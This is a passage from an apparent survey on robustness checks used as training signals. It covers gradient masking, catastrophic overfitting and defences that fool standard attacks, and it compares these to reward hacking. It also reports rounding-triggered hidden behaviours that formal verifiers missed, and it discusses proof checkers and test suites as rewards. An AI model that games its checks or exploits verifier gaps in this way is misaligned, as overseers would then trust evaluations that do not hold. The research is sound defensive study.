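A picture with a single colour value shows two ways this can happen. Let δ run from −1 to 1, in units of ε, and suppose the correct class wins by a margin of 1 − 4δ. The network is wrong whenever δ is above ¼. The margin falls as δ rises, so FGSM tries δ = 1, finds a margin of −3, and training raises the margin there. One way to do so is to bend the line upwards beyond the halfway point:

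*m*(δ) = 4|δ − ½| − 1.

FGSM still tries δ = 1, but the margin there is now 1, so the network passes. It remains wrong for every δ between ¼ and ¾, and training on this loss will not correct that. Two PGD steps of ¼ would reach δ = ½, where the margin is −1.

The other way is to make the gradient point the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose the margin is 1 − 2δ, which is negative when δ is above ½, and training adds a tiny ripple around δ = 0 that makes the margin increase with δ at exactly that point. FGSM then lowers δ to −1, where the margin is 3, and misses the failures that remain above ½. PGD would also miss them if it started at 0, because it would step down out of the ripple and then step back up into it. From almost any other starting point it would climb to δ = 1 and find a failure, which is one reason to start at random.

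Researchers call this *gradient masking*. The network's gradients no longer lead an attack to its failures, although the failures remain.

### An attack that raises accuracy

Large image classifiers showed the problem early. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on the full ImageNet dataset, replacing half the pictures in each batch with versions altered by FGSM. The trained network classified 76.6% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 88.7% when FGSM altered them by up to 8/255.

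Kurakin and his co-authors called this *label leaking*. The FGSM formula contains the correct label *y*, so the change it makes to a picture depends on that label, and they believed the network had learned to recognise the change. They recommended a one-step attack that does not use the label and pushes the picture towards the class the network rates least likely. A network they trained and tested with that attack scored 77.3% on unaltered pictures and 73.4% on attacked ones, so the attack no longer raised its accuracy.

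However, *leaking* may be the wrong word. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that never used the true label. It argues that the effect follows naturally from one-step training, after which a step along the gradient can reduce the loss. This happens in the ripple example, where FGSM raises the margin from 1 to 3 without the network needing to recognise anything.

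Switching attacks didn't make the network robust either. Against changes of up to 16/255, a network trained on the least-likely-class attack was 73.9% accurate under that attack, but 1.5% accurate under a many-step version of it. An ordinary network scored 0.7%.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) then examined this network to find out why. It compared the one-step attack with a many-step one on 1,000 pictures. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that the many-step attack found, but on the trained network it reached only 7%. The directions the two attacks chose were also less similar on the trained network, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13. The loss around the pictures had become sharply curved, so a gradient measured at the picture was a poor guide to the rest of the ball. The loss had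 not become flat, since the average gradient was larger in the trained network than in the ordinary one.

They also computed changes to pictures on one network and tested them on another. An attacker with full access to a network should do more damage than one who has to guess. This was true of the ordinary network, which misclassified 69.6% of pictures when the attack used the network's own gradients and at most 43.8% when the changes came from another network. The trained network showed the reverse, with 26.6% errors when the attack used its own gradients and 36.3% when the changes were computed on an undefended network.

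Changes computed on the trained network were weak against other networks too. They caused an undefended Inception v4 to misclassify 31.1% of pictures, compared with 39.2% for changes computed on the ordinary Inception v3. So training had weakened the attack, apart from any resistance the network had gained. Tramèr and his co-authors compare this to reward hacking.

To fix this, they added attacked pictures computed in advance on other, finished networks. The network in training can't influence those networks' gradients, so it can't make these pictures easier by distorting its own. Networks trained this way were strongly resistant to attacks computed on other networks, and one of them won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. The method doesn't guarantee robustness to an attacker who uses the network's own gradients.

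### Catastrophic overfitting

These results persuaded many researchers that one-step training was useless except at very small radii. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived it by starting the single step from a random point in the ball. The table shows the paper's results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with accuracies in per cent. The stronger attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

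| Attack used in training | Unaltered pictures | Under the stronger attack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, starting at the picture | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

Two of the five networks have no robustness, but their accuracy on unaltered pictures does not reveal this. Both are more accurate on those pictures than the seven-step network, which is the most robust.

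*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) used the same set-up and tracked accuracy under both attacks during plain FGSM training. Until about the 23rd epoch (one pass through the training pictures), the two attacks agreed closely, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then accuracy under FGSM suddenly jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Wong and his co-authors had named this *catastrophic overfitting*. It is a clear case of evasion, because a developer who watched only the training attack would have thought the network's robustness had doubled.

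The collapsed networks resemble the first example above. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on one, the changes it found tended to lie partway between the original picture and the edge of the ball, whereas on a robust network they lay near the edge. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) drew cross-sections of the ball and found a new boundary between classes along the direction of the FGSM step, where a small step fooled the network but the full step did not.

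Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network on a different one-step attack, which sets both the direction and the length of its step. That network collapsed too, but in a different way. Longer changes still did more damage than shorter ones, but the attack had begun to produce changes too short to fool the network. They therefore define catastrophic overfitting without reference to FGSM, as a sudden rise in accuracy under the weaker attack used in training together with a sudden fall under a stronger one.

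Wong and colleagues suspected that the network failed because FGSM trained it only on corners of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to finish at a corner. Training on this restricted attack gave 50.64% accuracy under strong PGD, compared with 50.48% for the usual version. Training on corners is therefore enough if the attack finds damaging ones, and the network failed because FGSM chooses each corner from a single gradient.

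They found a simpler explanation for the random start as well. On average it makes the change to the picture smaller, and a straight line predicts the loss better over a short distance than a long one. Shortening the plain FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, with no randomness, gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, against 45.60% for the random start. (In both cases they stopped training before any collapse.)

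A random start postpones the failure. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli raised the workable radius to 11/255 by leaving out the clipping after the step. Longer training can also bring the failure back. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports it at around epoch 30 for plain FGSM and around epoch 180 with a random start.

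Another approach is to penalise the curvature that makes the attack fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how well the gradient at a picture agrees with the gradient at a random point η nearby:

cos(∇<sub>*x*</sub> ℓ(*x*), ∇<sub>*x*</sub> ℓ(*x* + η)).

The value is 1 if the loss is linear across the ball and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It dropped sharply when the FGSM network collapsed. Adding a loss term that rewards agreement between the gradients prevented the collapse at every radius tested, up to 16/255, but slowed training.

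Detecting the collapse takes much less computation. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training pictures and stopped training when accuracy under that attack suddenly fell. With this early stopping, the plain FGSM network reached 38.86% accuracy under the stronger attack. The five-step attack could detect the failure because it was not part of the loss, so training did not directly optimize the network to defeat it.

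### Adding interval bounds to the attack

Combining the attack's loss with the IBP loss should make it harder for a network to profit from misleading the attack, because a dip hidden inside the ball still counts in the interval bounds. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested this idea. Their main method, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two losses:

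*L* = *L*<sub>attack</sub><sup>1−α</sup> · *L*<sub>IBP</sub><sup>α</sup>.

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure IBP. The attack was N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds more random noise than Wong's and omits the clipping. The table shows the percentage of test pictures on which a seven-layer network withstood AutoAttack, averaged over five training runs. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

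| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 24/255 | CIFAR-100, ε = 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| N-FGSM with IBP (Exp-IBP) | 38.44 | 20.72 | 14.79 | 3.25 |
| IBP alone | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |

At the two larger radii on CIFAR-10, one-step training collapses, and adding the IBP term prevents this. Pure IBP, which uses no attack, does better still and beats ten-step PGD. Almost all of its robustness is provable. At 24/255, the network withstood AutoAttack on 16.73% of images, and interval bounds alone certified 16.56%. At 8/255, where training on the one-step attack works, the IBP term adds less than a percentage point and PGD remains ahead.

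On CIFAR-100 the added term also prevents the collapse, but PGD gives far better results than any of the IBP methods. De Palma and his co-authors chose the strength of the IBP term to maximise robustness, and report that this caused a relatively large drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, adding a certified loss caused the failure it was supposed to prevent. N-FGSM alone did not collapse at ε = 12/255, but N-FGSM with IBP added through the weighted sum described earlier (MTL-IBP) did. The researchers attribute this to the depth of that network. Interval bounds widen with every layer, and before training its IBP loss was more than ten billion times larger than that of the seven-layer network. When the IBP loss is that large, a small weight lets training settle at a point where the IBP term has little effect, and a larger weight makes training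 unstable. Multiplying the losses handles such differences better because it works on a logarithmic scale.

The IBP term is therefore most useful when the attack is weak and the network is shallow enough for the bounds to carry information.

### Defences that beat the standard attack

People can also produce gradient masking by design. By 2018 researchers routinely tested new defences against many-step attacks, and several papers reported defences that withstood them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine had been presented, without proof, as robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attack. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

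The seven defences spoiled the gradient in different ways. Some processed the picture with an operation that has no usable gradient, such as one that removes noise in discrete steps. Since the processed picture looks much like the original, Athalye and his co-authors ran the operation as normal but computed the gradient as if it had left the picture unchanged. Other defences altered the picture or the network at random each time, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. A few passed the picture through a long chain of computations that made the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. The attackers avoided this chain by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables.

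Without any adversarial training their designers had added, four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy under the new attacks. Two others fell to 5% and 9%. The last kept 55%, but Athalye and his co-authors showed that its underlying principle gave no protection and that only imperfections in the implementation stopped their best attack.

Their inventors had tested these designs against the attack, and reviewers had accepted papers whose defences passed. Even without gradient descent against the attack, publishing whatever survives a standard attack selects for defences whose weaknesses that attack misses. A developer who adjusts a training recipe after each failure creates a similar selection effect.

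Athalye and his co-authors list signs that an attack has failed because it is weak, rather than because the classifier is robust. One-step attacks may do better than many-step ones, or changes computed on another network may do better than those computed on the target itself, as in Tramèr's experiment. Random guessing may find failures that a gradient-based attack misses. Allowing larger changes may not make the attack more successful, even though an attack with no limit on the size of its changes should defeat any classifier. They warn that these signs may not cover every case.

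### How well many-step training has held up

The two defences in the review that did not rely on spoiled gradients both used adversarial training. The cascade method, from the paper that questioned label leaking, kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about half the usual radius. Mądry's PGD training kept 47% at the full radius, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict the claims in Mądry's paper.

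Mądry and colleagues had trained that network on a seven-step attack. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures, 50.0% of those altered by the seven-step attack and 45.8% of those altered by a twenty-step one. Accuracy under the training attack therefore overstated robustness by about four points, compared with 87 points for the collapsed FGSM network.

To see whether PGD was missing worse failures, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different places in the ball, but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. This suggests that attacks using gradients will seldom do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that an isolated point with a far higher loss could still exist.

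Exact proofs test robustness more directly, but they are feasible only for small networks. Wong and colleagues trained two such networks on MNIST, one with PGD and one with their random-start FGSM, then ran a solver that calculates robustness exactly. At ε = 0.1, the PGD network withstood the strong attack on 97.66% of test images and was provably robust on 96.7%. The FGSM network's figures were 97.53% and 96.8%. The attack therefore overestimated robustness by about one point, and the FGSM result shows that one-step training can produce real robustness when it avoids collapse.

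PGD training probably resists masking because the attack starts at a new random point each time and measures the gradient repeatedly, so a network would need misleading gradients throughout the ball to defeat it. PGD training also requires a much larger network. Mądry and his co-authors found that small networks trained on PGD assigned every picture to the same class.

Evaluation has changed too. Athalye and his co-authors point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because a single success is enough to defeat the defence. A convincing evaluation therefore includes attacks designed for the particular defence. Researchers also run AutoAttack, which De Palma and colleagues describe as the standard way to measure robustness reliably. It combines PGD-style attacks with a random search, which needs no gradients and so can expose gradient masking. But AutoAttack is itself a fixed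 and public suite, and De Palma and colleagues chose their settings by how well networks did against it on images set aside for the purpose. Choosing settings this way still puts some optimisation pressure on AutoAttack, though far less than including it in the loss would.

The best classifiers label nearly every unaltered CIFAR-10 picture correctly, but robust accuracy is still well below that. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024 with a very large network and many generated training pictures, compared with 42% for the much smaller network of Melis and colleagues. These robust accuracies are not guaranteed, and Kaulen and colleagues note that networks trained on attacks may still fail against stronger ones.

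Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that many defences that had done well against fixed sets of attacks failed against attacks adapted to them.

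## Verified networks that still fail

No attack, however well adapted, can overturn a correct robustness proof. Verified networks have still failed, sometimes because the proof's specification didn't match what people wanted, and sometimes because the program running on the computer didn't exactly compute the mathematical function the proof describes.

### Digits that change inside the ball

Requiring the same answer everywhere in the perturbation ball makes sense only if every picture in the ball shows the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Pixel brightness in MNIST runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so at ε = 0.4 each pixel can change by up to two fifths of the full range.

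The researchers used a program to alter 100 test digits within the limit. For each one, the program found a training picture of a different digit that looked similar after small rotations and shifts, and used that picture as a guide. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.4, 37% of the program's changes and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

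The researchers gave the same pictures to a network trained with CROWN-IBP, one of the methods compared earlier. Its developers had proved that it was at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's pictures, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct and the check is sound, but the specification requires the network to keep the original label, which is wrong for these pictures.

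Training for robustness made this failure more common. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on PGD attacks with radii from 0 to 0.4, and those trained at larger radii agreed with people less often about the altered digits. On digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with them 33% of the time, while a network trained on PGD at that radius never did. A network trained at 0.2 also did worse than an ordinary one on changes of 0.3 or more, even though its resistance to ordinary attacks would not extend that far.

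A simplified version of the paper's toy problem shows why. Each input has two numbers. The first, *x*₁, is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true class. The second, *x*₂, is +1 or −1. In the real world, the sign of *x*₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, but in the dataset researchers collected, it matches 95% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way will use *x*₁ and always be right.

Suppose the network is now trained on a check with ε = 0.99. A perturbation of that size can flip the sign of *x*₁ but not of *x*₂. In the worst case, a network that uses *x*₁ is therefore always wrong, while one that uses *x*₂ still scores 95% on the dataset, and a verifier can prove this accuracy. So the loss favours *x*₂, but outside the dataset the certified network does barely better than chance.

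MNIST contains such *overly robust features*. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. The number of pixels brighter than ½ helps to identify an eight in this dataset, and changing pixel values by 0.4 hardly affects that number, but it is presumably of little use for recognising handwriting in general. The test set was tidied in the same way as the training set, so certified accuracy doesn't expose the problem.

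One remedy is to rotate and shift the training digits so that the network cannot rely on their being neatly aligned. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network. Another idea is to replace pixel distance with a measure that always puts pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things. Tramèr and his co-authors proved that building such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example.

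The demonstration applies to unusually large changes. A radius of 0.4 is 102/255, almost 13 times the 8/255 common for colour photographs. The paper also cites studies of smaller changes, in which 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures and 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print. Those radii are still two to three times the usual one, but De Palma's experiments with one-step attacks went up to 24/255.

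### The function and the program

In exact arithmetic, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> is 1. In single precision it is 0, because the format keeps only 24 significant binary digits and 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 needs 25, so the computer rounds that sum to 2<sup>24</sup> before subtracting. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives 1. Reordering the calculation as 2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 gives 1 in both formats. A neuron may add up thousands of numbers, in an order that depends on the software library, the chip and how many pictures the program processes at once.

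Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can falsify a verifier's claims. They first proved that there are always inputs on which a network is only barely robust. Suppose a network robustly classifies one picture as a seven and misclassifies another. If the first picture changes gradually into the second, the worst-case margin within the ball around it falls continuously from positive to negative. However small the rounding error, some picture along the way has a positive margin smaller than that error. An exact verifier should pass the network on that picture, although a rounding error could change the classification.

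They then searched for such pictures, using networks trained on PGD attacks and a verifier called MIPVerify, which is meant to be sound and complete. For each of 32 MNIST digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, they looked for a version that MIPVerify only just passed, and then for a picture within the ball that the running network classified differently. They tried five standard ways of computing the same convolution, a basic operation in image networks. Of the 320 combinations of image and method, 82 gave a counterexample. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, gave counterexamples for 32 of the 64 images.

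False proofs were harder to get from CROWN, whose bounds are looser than MIPVerify's. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the near-miss versions, so its bounds were loose enough to absorb the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard got a false proof only by designing a network to produce one.

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and *practically sound* if they contain every output that the deployed program might produce. The difference already appears in a sum of four numbers in single precision:

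1 + 1 + 2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> = 2, but 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> = 0.

A verifier that uses interval arithmetic and follows the first order gets the interval [2, 2], because every step is exact. That interval contains the true value but not the 0 that a program using the second order would output. If the verifier follows the second order and rounds its bounds outwards, it gets [0, 4], which contains both values.

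Szász and his co-authors proved that this holds in general. The interval that interval arithmetic produces always contains the exact value, and its lower bound also covers every possible run if the calculation adds the numbers in the order that gives the smallest result. Other orders don't guarantee this, and when a program may add numbers in any order, there is some sum for which the interval misses a possible output. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't reliably find the right order, and the researchers suspect that finding it is computationally intractable in general.

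To test real verifiers, researchers added hidden behaviours to an MNIST network, each triggered by a feature of the computer's arithmetic. The altered networks were either 98.11% or 0.11% accurate, depending on the conditions. On a graphics processor, one network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the program received ten pictures at a time instead of one.

The researchers tested eight verifiers on 100 digits: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All eight missed a behaviour triggered by a change of precision. All eight caught the easiest of three behaviours triggered by the order of addition and missed the hardest. The last four listed also caught the middle one, which the researchers attribute to luck. The hardest behaviour did not appear in any of the eight set-ups in which they ran the networks, so the result shows a gap in the verifiers'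 coverage but does not show that a user would encounter the behaviour.

### Whether ordinary training finds rounding errors

In all these cases, people went looking for the failure. When a check serves as a training signal, it matters more whether training would find such failures without anyone looking for them. The best evidence comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), which studied networks trained specifically to earn certificates.

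The certifier in question calculates a number *L*, the fastest rate at which the margin between two classes can change as the picture changes. It certifies a picture *x* if

*m*(*x*) > *L* · ε

for every rival class, where ε limits the straight-line distance between pictures. Earlier researchers had formally verified the certifier, and it computes in exact arithmetic, so its own calculations introduce no rounding errors. The network it certifies, however, runs in single precision.

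Murray easily found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. The networks' usual radii are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. At those radii, Murray ran an attack on every certified test picture and found no counterexample. The attack could have missed some, but most certificates had margins far larger than the rounding errors.

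The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that large quantities cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors on a computer. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. It also refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued for CIFAR-10.

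There is evidence that a malicious developer can exploit rounding, but none so far that training on a certificate leads to this by itself. Gradient training does little to encourage it, because the gradient formulas treat arithmetic as exact and so carry almost no information about rounding. The loss also doesn't reward a network for answering differently on another computer.

Other kinds of optimisation can find numerical quirks. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes networks that, on paper, could compute only linear functions. The researchers trained them with evolution strategies, which vary the weights at random and favour the variants that score well. The resulting weights exploited rounding to solve problems no linear function can solve. *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2018) describes a search for aircraft-landing software that achieved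 near-perfect braking through a loophole in the simulator's force calculation. These methods score what the program actually does, including its numerical errors. Reinforcement learning does too, so it could in principle reinforce such an effect if it occurred during training and increased the reward.

Ordinary networks contain inputs on which rounding changes the answer. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The researchers ran each model through a compiler, which rewrites a network to run faster, and searched for inputs on which its top two classes were nearly tied. In 31 models, they found input patterns that reliably changed the answer after compilation. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but any classifier with a continuous output has near ties between classes. These models also had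 no robustness certificates, so the changes didn't prove any certificate wrong.

### Repairs and their costs

A tempting repair is to verify a slightly larger radius than necessary and hope the difference absorbs the rounding. Jia and Rinard reject this because a network can amplify rounding errors by an unknown amount. Murray instead calculates a bound *E* on how far rounding can move the margin, both at the picture and anywhere else in the ball, and requires

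*m*(*x*) − *L* · ε − *E* > 0,

where *m*(*x*) is now the margin that the computer actually produces. This check rejected every false certificate Murray had found. It also rejects some pictures on which the network is robust. In the table, the middle column of figures uses worst-case bounds on the rounding, and the last replaces some of them with measurements from a double-precision run of the same network. HIGGS is a dataset of simulated particle collisions.

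| Dataset | Certified if rounding is ignored (%) | Certified with worst-case rounding (%) | Certified with measured rounding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The correction affects CIFAR-10 most because its pictures contain many colour values, which makes the rounding bound large relative to the small certified radius. Each certificate takes only milliseconds. In double precision the correction removed no certificates, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method could certify nothing. This is a serious limit because specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

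Verifiers that track the numbers in more detail can lose more of their certifications when they allow for rounding. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 41.26% of the pictures with GPUPoly's certification when GPUPoly ignored rounding in the network. That share fell to 3.00% when GPUPoly allowed for single-precision rounding, and the allowance was still too lenient. GPUPoly adds rounding terms at every multiplication, and they grow through the layers.

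Another approach is to change the network's arithmetic. In *fixed-point arithmetic*, all numbers are multiples of a fixed step, which makes rounding errors easier to bound. Jia and Rinard show how a related restriction could eliminate these errors. If every input to a layer is a multiple of *s*₀ and every weight is a multiple of *s*₁, the exact result must be a multiple of *s*₀*s*₁. As long as the computer's error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, whatever the order of addition. Developers must therefore train networks to work with numbers coarse enough to meet this condition. Jia and Rinard noted that this problem had received much less attention than robust training with ordinary numbers.

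A verifier could also use exact arithmetic, but its result would apply only if the network ran in exact arithmetic too. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that supported this. Szász and his co-authors suggest instead fixing the deployment environment so that the program always performs the same operations in the same order, and having the verifier follow that order and the environment's rounding rules. The guarantee then covers only that environment, so a developer who moves to a new chip or a faster library has to verify the network again.

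The most direct fix is to verify the program's code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what this can catch. In exact arithmetic, the function *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which some networks use in place of the ReLU, never falls as *x* rises, but in single precision it drops from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger *x*.

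Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. An earlier version of the benchmark led to large improvements in most of them within a year, but the researchers conclude that they aren't ready to verify neural network code.

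### Certificates and security

Even a correct certificate for the deployed program may protect a user less than its name suggests. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. One reason, mentioned earlier, is that a certified answer can be wrong. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would earn a certificate for all of them, even the ones it mislabels. An attacker may also alter a picture before the network receives it, and the altered picture can earn a certificate for its wrong label.

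This last objection needs a qualification, because a successful attack with a certified result must have moved the picture further than the certified radius. Suppose the attacked picture has a certificate of radius *r*, and the attacker moved it by no more than *r*. The original then lies within the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same label, and the attack changed nothing. Cullen and his co-authors accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within this limit, but real attackers don't have to stay within it.

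Attackers can also make changes that seem minor to a person but are large by the certificate's measure of distance. For example, a certificate might cover changes to a CIFAR-10 picture of up to 0.5 in straight-line distance. Altering all 3,072 colour values by just 3/255 moves the picture by about 0.65, which is outside that limit. Rotating or shifting a picture can also exceed the limit without changing what the picture shows.

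Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend giving certificates only to trusted users. Their broader worry is "security theater", in which a developer who has a guarantee stops maintaining other defences. They answer the objection that partial protection is still an improvement by saying that people are likely to mistake it for complete protection. The technical limits they describe follow from the definition of a certificate, but this answer is a prediction about how people will behave. It is a stronger reason to describe certificates more clearly than to abandon them.

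They also want certificates to cover larger regions, since current ones often leave out some changes that people cannot see. The MNIST results show that this can backfire when the limit on pixel changes is fixed. The certified region was large enough to contain images of other digits, so training for robustness across it made networks insensitive to the differences between digits.

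## Proof checkers and test suites as rewards

Developers can use software to check the proofs and programs that language models write. A *proof checker* accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from what came before. A *test suite* runs a program on chosen inputs and accepts it if the answers are right. Both return a clear pass or fail without a human grader, which makes them convenient rewards for reinforcement learning. A proof checker is meant to be sound, which means it never accepts a false theorem, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an input nobody tried.

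### How a small kernel checks a large proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Its users usually write a proof as a script of *tactics*, commands that each fill in part of the argument, for example by simplifying an expression or combining several inequalities. The tactics build a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument that may be far longer than the script.

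The *kernel* is the small part of Lean that checks this record against a fixed set of rules. One rule is that if *f* proves "*A* implies *B*" and *a* proves *A*, then *f* applied to *a* proves *B*. The kernel accepts the term if every part obeys the rules and the whole proves the stated theorem. Tactics can be large, complicated and full of bugs, because the kernel will reject a wrong term from a faulty tactic.

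The kernel's verdict depends only on the term and the statement, not on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. Intense proof search therefore doesn't weaken the kernel's guarantee, though it may expose bugs in its implementation.

### Training on Lean's verdict

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then learned by reinforcement learning to find proofs that Lean accepts. Inaccurate translations probably did little harm at this stage, since a proof of a mistranslated theorem is still a valid proof and useful practice. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also generated many variations and trained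 on them. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Together with a geometry system it solved four, which Google DeepMind (2024) reported as silver-medal level.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes a similar training loop in more detail. The model repeatedly attempted problems it had not yet solved, and the developers added each proof that Lean accepted to its training data. For harder problems, a general-purpose model split the theorem into smaller steps and a small prover attempted each one. The developers then trained the model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In each round the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and each proof received a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so it provides no training signal when all 32 fail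 or all succeed. The developers therefore chose problems that were hard but solvable.

The largest model solved 88.9% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a collection of mostly school and competition mathematics, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. If the checker sometimes accepted wrong proofs at random, that many attempts would make the score meaningless, just as enough repeated runs of randomised smoothing will probably produce a false certificate. The kernel makes no such random errors, so, bugs aside, extra attempts can only produce more correct proofs.

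Lean has since checked the results of much larger searches. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a fluid obeying the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the search took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for one agent, and translating the argument into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. Anyone can repeat the check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. The problem is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have Lean versions.

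A reader who trusts Lean doesn't need to know how many failed arguments came before these proofs. The Navier–Stokes case is weaker evidence about Lean as a training signal, because most of the search apparently happened before the translation into Lean. DeepSeek's training tested the check more directly and exposed a flaw in it.

### Proving the wrong theorem

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes a statement written in Lean. Somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is faithful. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used problem sets, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 findings, 398 of them backed by mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The rest include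 false alarms, and many problems appear in several versions, so the totals do not give an error rate.

Some defects come from Lean's arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A mathematician who reads *a* − *b* = 0 will conclude that *a* equals *b*, but in Lean *a* may also be less than *b*. Division by zero gives 0 instead of an error.

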